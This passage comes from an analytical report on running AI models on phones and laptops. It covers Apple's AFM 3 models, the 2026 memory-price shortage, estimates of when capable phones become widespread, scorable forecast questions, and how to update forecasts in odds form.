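- Siri AI has to work on older iPhones that run only AFM 3 Core, so a feature that needs the larger model would leave many customers out.
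- A phone might be able to finish a long task but take ten minutes and a tenth of its battery to do it.
- Another developer might already have a better local model. LFM3-1.7B, for instance, can already complete some tasks in business apps, by Liquid AI's own account.
- Apple can charge for server use. PhoneArena reports that most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service, include increased access to the server features.

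Still, Apple has strong reasons to run as much as it can on the phone. It presents privacy as a main selling point, and it saves server costs on every request handled locally. Yet it tells developers not to use the on-device model for basic maths, so the model is probably not reliable enough at it. This supports the benchmark evidence that small models can do well on short, well-defined tasks before they can work dependably over many steps.

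### Gemini Nano and Microsoft's local models

Google and Microsoft divided the work between devices and data centres in much the same way in 2025. Google's local model, Gemini Nano, runs as part of Android. In May 2025 Google gave app developers ready-made functions that use it to summarise, proofread and rewrite text and to describe images. The Gemini assistant answered most questions from data centres.

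Microsoft's equivalent is Phi Silica, a model of about 3.3 billion parameters that summarises and rewrites text on the NPU of Copilot+ PCs. Mu, a model of about 330 million parameters, helps people find and change Windows settings. Microsoft's Copilot assistant relied on servers.

Both descriptions are more than a year old, so they may understate what the two companies run locally in late 2026. They are most useful for comparison with Apple. The three companies have different chips, software and business models, but all gave their local models short tasks with limited input and kept the general assistant mainly on servers. Apple's choices are therefore less likely to be due only to a weak model.

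The companies also chose models of similar size. Apple's AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, Phi Silica has 3.3 billion, and the larger Gemini Nano of 2023 had 3.25 billion. Enthusiasts often run models with 9 billion parameters or more on the same kinds of device, but they can close other apps first. A model built into the operating system has to share memory with everything else, so it may be less capable than the best model an enthusiast can run. Apple's flash-based design reduces that disadvantage.

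### Demonstrations, previews, defaults and moved tasks

An announcement can refer to anything from one successful run to a feature that millions of people use, so the technology's stage of development matters more than the announcement's wording.

| Stage | What it establishes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | The model can run in conditions its maker chose | Bonsai 27B on an iPhone |
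| Developer preview | Outsiders can test the model, though it may still change | AFM 3, June 2026 |
| Shipped default | The maker accepts the quality, speed and battery use for ordinary customers | Dictation with Core Advanced |
| Task moved from server to device | A local model meets a standard that used to need a server | No clear case in Apple's 2026 release |

A demonstration is mostly evidence about memory and speed. It can refute a claim that a model won't fit on a phone by showing the model running, but the maker picks the prompts and may stop before the phone gets hot.

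A developer preview is weak evidence of capability by itself, but it lets outsiders look for failures and run tests that can be much more informative. Apple says it opened AFM 3 to developers on 8 June and released the finished operating systems on 14 September, which gave developers 14 weeks with test versions. Simon's measurements came six weeks after the final release.

Shipping a feature as the default is evidence of capability, because the maker has to deal with the complaints, but only for the task the feature performs. Core Advanced's use in dictation shows that a phone can turn speech into clean text, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the same model can plan a trip. Apple offers the improved dictation only in English, so it isn't evidence about other languages. A beta label also weakens the evidence, and Siri AI launched as a beta.

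A feature's absence says less. Siri AI isn't available in China because Apple still has to satisfy regulators there, whatever the phones can do.

The most informative event would be a company moving a task from its servers to the device without making the results worse. The company would know how well the server version worked, so its decision would amount to a comparison of the two on real requests. If the task launched on servers in 2026 and moved to phones in 2028, phones would have reached the required standard for it after a lag of at most two years. A move that lowered quality would only show that the company wanted to save money.

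Apple presents Core Advanced's main jobs, the new voices and dictation, as improvements on its earlier systems, so neither is clearly a case of work moving from servers to the device.

Image Playground, Apple's image generator, moved in the opposite direction. The original 2024 version created all its images on the device. The 2026 version uses a server model, ADM 3 Cloud, and Apple includes it among the features that will have usage limits. Apple now wanted photorealistic pictures and more precise editing, and it chose a server to provide them.

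Phones could already produce the images that Apple considered good enough in 2024, but by 2026 Apple had raised its standard. The forecast "image generation will run on phones" therefore came true in 2024 and then, for this feature, stopped being true. To be checkable, a forecast has to specify the quality of the output as well as the task.

### Reported talks between Apple and PrismML

In July 2026, *Apple talking to startup that could cram GPT-class AI into iPhone* (Chawake, 2026) relayed a report that Apple was in talks with PrismML, the company behind the Bonsai models. This report deserves very little weight, because large companies talk to many start-ups and Apple might well have wanted a meeting even if PrismML's compression only looked interesting.

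The talks would also matter less than they seem, because Apple already stores its weights at about two bits each. PrismML's binary format, at 1.125 bits, would reduce that by a little over 40%, but Bonsai's benchmark scores suggest that going from ternary to binary weights lowers quality considerably. Apple also has less need to make the experts as small as possible because it keeps them in flash, though smaller experts would still load faster and use less bandwidth. A published agreement would show more commitment than talks, but only a shipped model would show that the method met Apple's standards.

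### Edge0-145B on a laptop

Edge0, a developer of on-device models, has made the most ambitious recent claim. On 12 November 2026 it released Edge0-145B, a mixture-of-experts model with 145 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at each step. Based on its own testing, the company says the model runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens per second with 29 GB of peak memory, and competes with certain frontier cloud models in coding and reasoning (Edge0, 2026).

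The claimed 29 GB memory peak is hard to reconcile with the design, because Edge0 says that system memory holds a library of experts of about 40 GB. The peak might count only graphics memory, but Edge0's example laptop is a MacBook Pro, where the processor and graphics share one pool of memory. Either the library isn't fully loaded or the peak leaves it out, and which of these is true could determine whether someone needs a 32 GB laptop or a 64 GB one.

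Edge0-145B may also not be comparable with an ordinary model of 145 billion parameters. Another 48 GB of what Edge0 calls vocabulary data stays on the laptop's drive, and the model looks up this data as needed instead of using it in every calculation. Together with the 40 GB of experts, that makes 88 GB for 145 billion parameters, or about 4.9 bits each. If both parts use the same precision, more than half of the parameters are in the vocabulary data.

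The speed is believable, but only on an expensive machine. At 4.9 bits each, 10 billion active parameters take about 6 GB. Reading that much 80 times a second needs about 490 GB per second of bandwidth, almost three times what Apple's M6 provides. Speculative decoding, which Edge0 uses, would reduce the bandwidth needed. The company puts typical power draw at about 120 watts, which would drain a large laptop battery of about 100 watt-hours in about 50 minutes.

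Edge0's claim about a smaller model could matter more for phones. Edge0 says its 35-billion-parameter model writes more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max in about 2.5 GB of memory. That is less than 0.6 bits per weight, too little to hold all the weights, so most of them presumably stay in flash, as in Apple's design. The phone's memory bandwidth allows the claimed speed, since the phone could reach 46 tokens per second even if it read all 2.5 GB for every token.

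Edge0 illustrates how small on-device models have been by comparing its own with Gemini Nano at 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. Those are the sizes of the 2023 versions, so the comparison exaggerates how suddenly on-device models have grown.

None of these calculations measures the quality of the answers, and a maker's own averages can hide serious failures, as PrismML's did with Bonsai 2. But Edge0 has released its weights and software, so anyone with a suitable laptop can check the memory use in a few minutes. Checking the claim to rival frontier models will take independent tests on long tasks.

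## Memory prices, phone sales and the spread of capable devices

Forecasts of when a phone will first run a given model should be separate from forecasts of when most people will own such a phone. A single new flagship can settle the first date, but the second depends on how much memory ordinary phones had when people bought them, often years earlier. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, for example, reached its first phones in September 2026 but probably runs on only about 4% of the phones in use.

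A regulator worried about misuse may care most about the first capable device, since one is enough to do harm. An app developer who wants to stop paying for servers needs most customers to own a capable device. The memory shortage of 2026 has little effect on when the first such device appears, but it could delay widespread ownership by years.

### A shortage driven by data centres

Phones use DRAM as working memory and NAND flash for storage, and both became much more expensive in 2026. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, estimated in February that the contract price of a common phone combination, 8 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of flash, had risen nearly 200% in a year. In the second quarter, the price of LPDDR5X, the fast DRAM in newer phones, rose 78–83%, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26* (2026). IDC estimated in *Global Smartphone Shipments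 Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) that by October, memory cost phone makers about 350% more than a year earlier.

Figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, imply a similar increase. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that Counterpoint found DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). The close match is partly coincidence, because Counterpoint counted every kind of DRAM, including the expensive types used in AI servers.

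Data centres are the main cause. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects their total capital spending to rise by 50% in 2027, so their spending on memory would more than double. Memory makers earn higher profits from servers than from phones, so they have moved production towards servers. Drawing on TrendForce's research, 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026) reports that phone makers therefore still struggle to get enough DRAM, even though they are building fewer phones.

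Laptops and gaming cards face the same competition. TrendForce expects that the supply of PC memory may shrink in 2027 and that server DRAM will limit production of GDDR7, the memory used in cards such as the RTX 5090.

### Fewer phones sold, but more memory in the average one

Phone makers have responded by raising prices, dropping cheap models and cutting memory. TrendForce finds that high-end phones are settling at 12 GB, with fewer 16 GB versions, while mid-range phones are going back to 8 GB and entry-level ones to about 4 GB. It still expects the average phone made in 2026 to have 8.5 GB, 10% more than in 2025.

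Average memory per phone can rise without any model gaining memory. Suppose a maker produces 30 phones with 4 GB, 40 with 8 GB and 30 with 12 GB, for an average of 8 GB. If it stops producing half of the 4 GB phones, the average rises to 8.7 GB, but there are still only 30 phones with 12 GB. TrendForce similarly attributes the 2026 increase to makers producing fewer low-end phones and phasing out the smallest memory sizes.

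IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) reports that shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter. IDC expects the average price of all phones to rise 27.6% in 2026, to $581. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition* (2026) reports that total shipments fell in the third quarter by 22% according to IDC and by 20% according to Omdia. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 1.3% over the year, so the losses are mostly among Android phones.

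Phone makers expect 2027 to be worse. Gangwar (2026), in *Apple, Samsung, and other phone makers lower 2027 sales targets*, relays a report from supply-chain sources that vivo has cut its target from 85 million phones to 60 million and Xiaomi has cut its own by 25%. Counterpoint forecasts that shipments will fall 13.9% in 2026 and another 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

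### When memory might get cheaper

Most forecasters expect little relief from high memory prices before 2028. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. In late November TrendForce said that prices might stop rising in the second half of 2027 and would fall from early 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). If server demand weakens sooner, TrendForce expects prices to start falling in the last quarter of 2027. IDC, however, expects prices to keep rising until at least 2028.

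These dates deserve some scepticism, because forecasters have already revised their estimates of how far phone shipments will fall. In August, Counterpoint expected a fall of 1.4% in 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint预测2026年全球智能手机出货量下降14.3%，三星、华为逆势增长* (2026). Three months later, it expected a fall of 6% that year.

Memory prices can also stay high for years after they start falling. If DRAM costs 4.5 times its old price and then gets 10% cheaper every quarter, it takes about three and a half years to return to that price. Phone makers might add memory well before then, but they would probably want to see lower prices before planning a new model around them. Ordinary phones may therefore not get more memory until late 2028 or 2029.

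### Growth in memory and bandwidth

Even before the shortage, phone memory grew slowly compared with how fast small models improve. I-Connect007's *Average Memory Content for Smartphones to Grow 33.4% Annually* (2017) forecast an average of about 3.2 GB per phone for 2017. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphones Beat DRAM Drum to Meet Performance Demand* put the average at almost 5 GB at the end of 2020, and the firm's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026) put it at 7.4 GB in December 2024 and 8.4 GB a year later. The average has therefore grown about 11% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles it every six to seven years.

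Apple accounted for much of the increase in 2025. MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that the average iPhone gained 2.2 GB of memory in a year, mainly because the iPhone 17 Pro moved to 12 GB. Among phones costing $100 to $599, average memory grew by only 2–3%.

Memory bandwidth in flagship phones has grown faster than memory capacity. The mid-range and entry-level bandwidth figures below are upper limits, calculated for LPDDR4X and LPDDR5 at standard speeds over a 64-bit connection.

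| Phone | Memory | Bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone 12 Pro (2020) | 6 GB | 34 GB/s |
| iPhone 17 Pro (2025) | 12 GB | 76.8 GB/s |
| iPhone 18 Pro (2026) | 12 GB | 115.2 GB/s |
| Typical mid-range phone (2026) | 8 GB | 34 GB/s (LPDDR4X) or 51 GB/s (LPDDR5) |
| Typical entry-level phone (2026) | 4 GB | 34 GB/s (LPDDR4X) |

From the iPhone 12 Pro to the iPhone 18 Pro, memory capacity grew by about 12% a year and memory bandwidth by about 22%. A mid-range phone with LPDDR4X has no more bandwidth than the iPhone 12 Pro had in 2020. Such a phone could run a 1 GB model at up to 34 tokens per second, but a 3.9 GB model at fewer than 9.

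### Phones that already qualify

Dubach notes in *On-Device AI Models Will Be The New Reason to Upgrade Your Phone* that Apple's basic AI features need an A17 Pro chip or later, which on phones means the iPhone 15 Pro of 2023 and most models since. AFM 3 Core Advanced, Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, needs an iPhone with 12 GB of memory.

The 4% estimate for Core Advanced is based on Counterpoint's average. If iPhones sold in December 2025 had either 8 or 12 GB, an average of almost 10 GB means about half had 12. IDC expects iPhones to make up 23.6% of 2026 shipments, so 12 GB iPhones are about 12% of all phones sold. Phones last about 42 months, and Apple has sold 12 GB iPhones for 15 months. That gives 12% × 15 ÷ 42, or about 4%. The true share may be a little lower, because Pro models sell especially well just after launch.

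A looser definition includes many more phones. In a white paper for the memory maker Micron, Counterpoint Research estimated that phones capable of running generative AI made up over 20% of shipments in 2024, and projected about 45% for 2027. A straight line between those figures gives 28% for 2025 and 37% for 2026. If people replace their phones every 3.5 years and no phones sold before 2024 are counted, about 24% of phones in use would meet this definition. That estimate could be too high, because Micron benefits if people expect phones to need more memory, and Counterpoint's projection didn't include the full effects of the shortage.

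### When half of phones in use would have 12 GB

The simplest way to estimate adoption is to assume that sales are steady and that every phone lasts exactly 3.5 years. The phones in use are then the ones sold in the last 3.5 years:

**share of phones in use that qualify = average share of sales that qualified over the last 3.5 years**

If every phone sold from today had 12 GB of memory, half of the phones in use would have it after 1.75 years. If 60% of the phones sold had it, reaching half would take 2.9 years. If only 30% did, the share in use would never reach half, because it can't rise above the share of sales.

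A reasonable starting point for 2026 is a 30% share for phones with 12 GB of memory. TrendForce puts the average at 8.5 GB. If all phones had 4, 8 or 12 GB, the 12 GB share would have to be 12.5 percentage points larger than the 4 GB share to produce that average, so the two could be 30% and 17.5%. Average memory has been growing by about 0.9 GB a year, which would mean the 12 GB share gains roughly 10 points a year and the 4 GB share loses a similar amount.

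At that rate, 40% of phones sold in 2027 would have 12 GB, followed by 50% in 2028, 60% in 2029 and 70% in 2030. Half of the phones in use would have 12 GB by spring 2030. At that point, the last 3.5 years would include a quarter of 2026's sales, all of those from 2027 to 2029 and a quarter of 2030's:

**(0.25 × 30% + 40% + 50% + 60% + 0.25 × 70%) ÷ 3.5 = 50%**

If the share of new phones that qualify grows steadily, half of phones in use will qualify 1.75 years (half a replacement cycle) after half of new phones do.

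If the share of sales stays at 30% through 2027 and 2028 and then resumes its rise, the date moves two years later, to spring 2032. TrendForce and Counterpoint describe something closer to this stall than to uninterrupted growth, since high-end phones are staying at 12 GB and mid-range ones are returning to 8 GB.

People are also keeping their phones longer. IDC (2026) counted 1.26 billion phones shipped in 2025, which implies about 4.4 billion in use if each is kept for 3.5 years. The declines Counterpoint forecasts would reduce yearly sales to about 1.02 billion by 2027. For the number of phones in use to stay the same, each would have to last about 4.3 years. The table shows the effect of a 4.5-year lifetime, rounded up from that figure.

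| Share of new phones with 12 GB | Phones last 3.5 years | Phones last 4.5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises 10 points a year from 30% in 2026 | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2030 |
| Stays at 30% for two years, then rises | Spring 2032 | Autumn 2032 |

The memory stall matters more here than slower phone replacement. On-device AI is unlikely to persuade many people to replace their phones sooner, at least for now. Only 17% of Americans consider AI a major influence on what they buy, according to a figure Dubach cites.

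The calculation leaves out two important effects. Expensive phones probably stay in use longer than cheap ones, often with a second owner, which would bring the dates forward. But the 12 GB share of sales can rise just because fewer cheap phones are sold. If the people who would have bought those phones keep their old ones instead, the share overstates progress, so a forecast should also count the number of 12 GB phones sold.

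The choice of memory threshold can matter more than any of this. Under the same three-size assumption, more than 80% of phones sold in 2026 have at least 8 GB. If sales stay at that level, phones with at least 8 GB will make up half of those in use by early 2029 at the latest, even without counting any sold before 2027. But many of these phones have slower chips, so a model may run poorly even with enough memory.

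### Do better compression and flash storage make memory less important?

The memory shortage arguably barely matters, because models shrink much faster than phone memory grows. At 11% growth a year, a phone that misses two years of growth has about 19% less memory than it would have had. If capability density doubles every 3.3 to 3.5 months, developers make up that difference in about one month. A model that needs a 12 GB phone today might have an equally good successor half its size within four months, long before most people replace their phones.

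This argument is convincing for short maths and coding tasks, where small models have improved quickly, but weaker for factual knowledge. On Li's fitted line, losing the memory lowers accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. Making that up takes about 11 months at the slow rate Li measured for models of a fixed size. Long agent tasks also need memory for the KV cache, which doesn't necessarily shrink with the weights. Lower-bit compression shrinks the weights, but developers have few bits left to remove.

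Flash storage is a more promising way around the shortage. Apple's 5 GB file of experts takes up only about 2% of a 256 GB phone, and DRAMeXchange's *Tight Supply of Low-Capacity NAND Flash* (2026) expects average phone storage to keep growing in 2026 despite higher prices. Flash may also get cheaper before DRAM does. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that flash contract prices were still expected to rise by 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026, but TrendForce now expects a surplus and falling prices in 2027.

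Apple keeps most of Core Advanced in flash, but the model still requires 12 GB of memory, perhaps because the active experts, the cache and the rest of the system must fit there at the same time. Flash storage is evidence that phones can hold larger models, but it is weaker evidence that more people will be able to use them, at least until a company ships a model of this kind for 8 GB phones.

High memory prices could also push phone makers toward the cloud. TrendForce says that brands are working with app developers to reduce memory use, but also expanding services that rely on the cloud. Even when a good enough local model exists, a maker may well send difficult requests to a server rather than pay for 4 GB more memory in every phone.

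## Milestones to watch, and how to revise a forecast when they arrive

The claim that phones or laptops will "reach the frontier" is too vague to score. In 2027 a phone might match an old frontier model on science questions and still fail most software tasks, and both sides could claim they were right. To be scorable, a forecast question must specify the device tier, memory limit, time limit, test, who runs the test, the date of the frontier models to match, and the deadline.

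### Questions that can be settled

A market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, had trouble because it defined some of these parts too loosely. The market, *What year will an o3-mini level model first run on a phone?*, counts a model if it does about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini on most benchmarks and writes at least 2 tokens per second on an ordinary phone. In 2026, traders put 68% on 2026 and 11% on 2027. They also put 13% on 2025, which was already over.

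The 13% probably reflects doubt about how the market's creator would rule. Nexa AI had claimed to run gpt-oss-20b on a phone, and one trader pointed out that this model was roughly level with o3-mini by OpenAI's own figures. But Nexa AI had compressed the model heavily and had not tested the compressed copy, so the creator was inclined not to count it.

The speed rule is also too lenient for a reasoning model. The creator chose 2 tokens per second because that is about as fast as people talk. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 83 minutes.

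The questions below are meant to avoid both problems. The laptop question is based on *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (Pateder, June 2026), which forecasts when an ordinary MacBook Air will run a model as good as Claude Fable 5. We take this to mean early 2029 for a machine with 16 GB of memory. Each question resolves to yes if one model meets every condition in its column by the deadline.

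| | Phone question | Laptop question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device | iPhone 18 Pro | MacBook Air with 16 GB, on sale in June 2026 |
| Memory limit | 6 GB at peak, with 4,000 tokens of text | 10 GB at peak, with 32,000 tokens of text |
| Time limit | Averages at least 60 on the phone benchmark with one minute per answer | 30 minutes per task, with unfinished tasks counted as failures |
| Test | GPQA Diamond, 16,000-token limit | Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1 |
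| Score to reach | 79 | Claude Fable 5's score |
| Frontier date | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Tester | Artificial Analysis for scores, Liquid AI for speed and memory | Artificial Analysis, or another tester independent of the model's maker |
| Copy tested | The compressed copy that runs on the phone | The compressed copy that runs on the laptop |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | 31 March 2029 |

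The phone conditions require one model to be capable, small and fast, and no model is known to meet them all yet. Qwen3.5 9B has scored 79 with reasoning switched off, but it needs 6.9 GB. It also ranked outside the top three in August when Artificial Analysis limited answers to one minute, so it scored at most 44 in that test. The best one-minute score on an iPhone 18 Pro was 52 in late November.

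To answer the laptop question, a tester would have to start running the index's tests on the compressed copy. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* lists a benchmark of consumer and semi-professional machines for late 2026, but that benchmark will compare speed, cost and power use. It could show whether a laptop meets the time limit, but not how the compressed copy scores on the index.

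If no independent tester runs the test, the question should be void, because resolving it to no would make it partly a forecast about testers' budgets. There is also a real risk that the test will change or disappear over two years. Artificial Analysis already expects to change the five tests in its phone benchmark. The safest rule is to keep using the last published version and to void the question if no independent tester will run that version.

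A forecast about laptops also needs to specify a memory size. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks, at six-month intervals, the best open-weight model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro. That machine has had 128 GB of memory since 2023, eight times as much as the laptop in the question. Its bandwidth rose from 400 to 614 GB per second over three chip generations, but its memory limit didn't change, so this comparison is a good way to isolate progress in models.

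Settling a forecast question requires a sharp threshold, but a near miss shouldn't change anyone's mind much. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one more correct answer adds half a point. If those questions are treated as a sample of all the similar questions that could have been written, a score near 79 has a standard error of about 3 points. A model that scores 78 misses the threshold in the phone question but is almost as strong a sign of progress as one that scores 79.

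### Ten milestones

Both questions have distant deadlines, so the table lists earlier signs. A result marked "up" should raise the probability of a yes on the two questions, and one marked "down" should lower it. Results between the two thresholds should change it little. The thresholds are judgements, set far enough from the latest figures that ordinary noise is unlikely to push a result past them.

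| Milestone (latest figure) | Up | Down | Source | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best one-minute score on an iPhone 18 Pro (52) | 60 or more | Below 55 | Artificial Analysis | June 2027 |
| Weights under 2 bits against 4-bit weights in equal memory (no full outside test) | Win by 3 points | Lose by 3 points | Artificial Analysis | December 2027 |
| Native arithmetic on weights of 2 bits or fewer in a default system feature (none documented) | Ships, and an outside test finds a 25% energy saving | Doesn't ship, or saves under 10% | Platform documents and an outside test | December 2028 |
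| Agentic task moved from server to device (no clear case) | One moves with no loss of quality | None moves | Apple, Google or Microsoft | December 2028 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, phone-size model (18, reported by Liquid AI) | 30 or more | Below 20 | Outside tester | December 2027 |
| Facts recalled on AA-Omniscience, under 10 billion parameters, no search (15%) | 20% or more | 16% or less | Artificial Analysis | December 2027 |
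| Lag on an RTX 5090 (about 12 months) | Next three record holders average under 9 months | They average over 15 months | Epoch AI | December 2027 |
| GLM-5.2's level on an RTX 5090 (7 points short) | Reached by June 2027 | Not reached by the deadline | Epoch AI | December 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5's level on a 128 GB laptop | Reached | Not reached | Hugging Face's method | December 2027 |
| Lag of the best open-weight model (93 days) | Under 2 months | Over 9 months | Raschka's method | December 2027 |

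Heavily compressed models could soon be tested against smaller models that use the same amount of memory, because Artificial Analysis plans to compare models by the memory they use. A win for the compressed models would suggest that heavy compression gives phones capabilities that a smaller model can't. A loss would mean that the memory limit is as tight as it looks, and forecasts that rely on compression should move to later dates.

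Listing a low-bit format on a specification sheet isn't enough to meet the low-bit arithmetic milestone, because Qualcomm already lists a 2-bit format without giving a speed or energy figure for it. Storing a model's weights in 2 bits isn't enough on its own either, because Apple did that years ago.

An outside tester should measure performance on long tasks, ideally with more than one test. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) reports that a model with 24 billion parameters scored 27.7 on AutomationBench, which sets tasks in business apps. Two weeks later, Liquid AI reported 41.3 for LFM3-1.7B, a model one-fourteenth the size. It also reported a lower score for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 (8.7) than for the older and smaller Qwen3.5 9B (15.1). Either the scores depend heavily on how much a developer has trained a model for this kind of task, or the set-ups differed. A single jump on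 AutomationBench would therefore be weak evidence about agents in general.

The threshold for factual recall is 5 points above the current record. Reaching it would be a clear break from the past trend, because Li's estimate for models of a fixed size implies a gain of about 2 points over the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions, so the standard error is about half a point and a 5-point gain is unlikely to be luck. The milestone uses accuracy alone because the combined score also rewards declining to answer.

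The trend in the lag depends heavily on the starting point, so the rule for which models to count has to be set before the data arrive. Raschka measured how far several open-weight models trailed on the day their weights came out. Starting from DeepSeek-R1, the lag roughly halved, from 130 days to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Llama 3.1 405B, which came out before all of them, was only 71 days behind, and a line from there to Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost flat. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026, but it is weak evidence about the trend because a better open model already existed. Counting the next three open models that set a record, whichever they are, prevents choosing models to fit a preferred trend.

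The open-weight milestone is in the table because most on-device models start from published weights. If the leading developers stopped publishing theirs, progress on phones could slow even if compression and chips kept improving.

### An early check on the laptop question

The 128 GB laptop is the most useful early sign for the laptop question, as some arithmetic shows. Claude Fable 5 came out around 9 June 2026, going by Raschka's dates, and by 4 November an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed it on the Progress Index. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has a trillion parameters, it would have to shrink about 65-fold to fit in 10 GB, which holds at most 15 billion parameters at 5.2 effective bits per weight. That takes six doublings of capability density. At 3.3 to 3.5 months per doubling, a 10 GB model would match Claude Fable 5 in summer 2028, more than half a year before the deadline.

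A match in February 2029 would need a doubling only every four and a half months. At that slower rate, a model of about 115 billion parameters should match Fable 5 by the end of 2027. It would take up about 75 GB, so it would fit on the 128 GB laptop.

Missing that date would weaken the forecast but not refute it. A model that fills 110 GB of the big laptop has to shrink 11-fold to fit in 10 GB, which takes about three and a half halvings. At the usual rate, fifteen months would still be enough. But if the big laptop hadn't reached the milestone by June 2028, only nine months would be left, and models would have to halve in size every 2.6 months, faster than the densing law's trend. A forecaster should then more or less give up on the laptop forecast.

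The calculation may be too optimistic anyway, since the densing law may not hold on such a broad index.

### Updating in odds form

When a milestone arrives or its deadline passes, the forecaster has to decide how far to move. The simplest way to do this consistently is to work with odds instead of probabilities:

**odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)**

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

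The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the forecast will come true, divided by its probability if the forecast won't. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the forecast will come true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The example below starts with a 30% prior (the probability before the new evidence) for the laptop question. All its percentages, including the prior, are invented to show the method.

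| Observation by December 2027 | Chance if the answer will be yes | Chance if it will be no | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | | | | 0.43 | 30% |
| A 128 GB laptop matches Fable 5 | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Weights under 2 bits win in equal memory | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.29 | 56% |
| No phone-size model reaches 30 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45% | 75% | 0.6 | 0.77 | 44% |

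Two pieces of good news and one piece of bad news move the forecast from 30% to about 44%. Their order doesn't matter because the three ratios multiply to 1.8 in any order.

The prior should come from past cases where possible. For the phone question, the investor Tunguz estimates that GPT-4o's level took 23 months to reach a phone. The deadline allows longer, 34 months after February 2025, but his estimate supports a much lower prior than that difference suggests, because it has no one-minute or 6 GB limit and relies on a nearly saturated coding test.

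### Choosing the ratio

Most people find it hard to name a likelihood ratio directly. It is easier to estimate how likely the milestone is to arrive by its deadline if the forecast is right, and how likely if the forecast is wrong. Writing down both percentages before the result is known also stops a forecaster from later dismissing bad news as irrelevant.

People tend to neglect the second percentage. A start-up would probably publish a dramatic demonstration whether or not its technology was going to succeed, so the demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, PrismML claimed that Bonsai 2 kept 98.2% of the original's score. The company would have wanted to publish a high average in either case, and the model later turned out to have scored zero on one set of long software tasks. A ratio of 1.1 would have been plenty for the announcement, while a full outside test with the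 same result might have justified 1.5 or 2.

Large ratios need a lot of justification. A ratio of 10 is only possible if the observation has at most a 10% chance when the forecast is false. Few milestones in the table come close to meeting that condition, since most of them could happen even if laptops fell just short of Fable 5.

Small errors in the ratios have a modest effect on the result. If the ratio for the 128 GB laptop were 1.5 instead of 2, the example would end at 37% instead of 44%. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much, so reporting the result to a decimal place is pointless.

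### A missed deadline is evidence

If meeting a milestone would raise a forecast, then missing it has to lower the forecast. The Terminal-Bench row shows why. Under the invented percentages, a phone-size model has a 55% chance of reaching 30 if the laptop question will resolve to yes, and a 25% chance if it won't. With a 30% prior, the overall chance of reaching 30 is:

**0.30 × 55% + 0.70 × 25% = 34%**

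On its own, success would raise the forecast from 30% to 49%, and failure would lower it to 20%. Success has a 34% chance and failure 66%, so the weighted average of the two revised forecasts is still 30%. Someone who raises the forecast after each success but doesn't lower it after each failure will end up too confident.

A missed milestone matters more when people strongly expected it. Suppose a faster iPhone next autumn has a 95% chance if the forecast is right and a 90% chance if it's wrong. If the phone appears, the ratio is 1.06, which is hardly worth recording, but if it doesn't, the ratio is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. An unlikely milestone matters more if it happens. With chances of 10% and 2%, the ratio is 5 if the milestone happens and 0.92 if it doesn't.

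The evidence from a miss also builds up before the deadline. If the Terminal-Bench result was equally likely to come at any time in the period, having no result by the halfway point gives a ratio of 72.5 ÷ 87.5, or about 0.83. When the deadline passes, the 0.6 replaces the 0.83, because multiplying by both would count the first half of the wait twice.

A milestone missed because nobody ran the test should count for much less than a bad score. Artificial Analysis has given no date for its comparison by memory, so if December 2027 passes without one, the ratio should be close to 1. It is more suspicious when a company that could easily run its own test reports nothing for a long time.

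### Several signals from one launch

Multiplying ratios is valid only when each new observation adds information the earlier ones didn't. Results from a product launch often don't meet this condition. The iPhone 18 Pro has 50% more memory bandwidth than its predecessor and runs LFM3-1.7B 51% faster. Rozier lists the new phone's top one-minute score as 52, against 47 for the older phone in August. These three encouraging results mostly come from the same faster memory, so multiplying in a separate ratio for each would overcount the evidence.

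If a forecaster gave each of them a ratio of 1.5, a 30% forecast would jump to 59%. Counting them once would take it to 39%. The correct formula for two observations, A and B, is:

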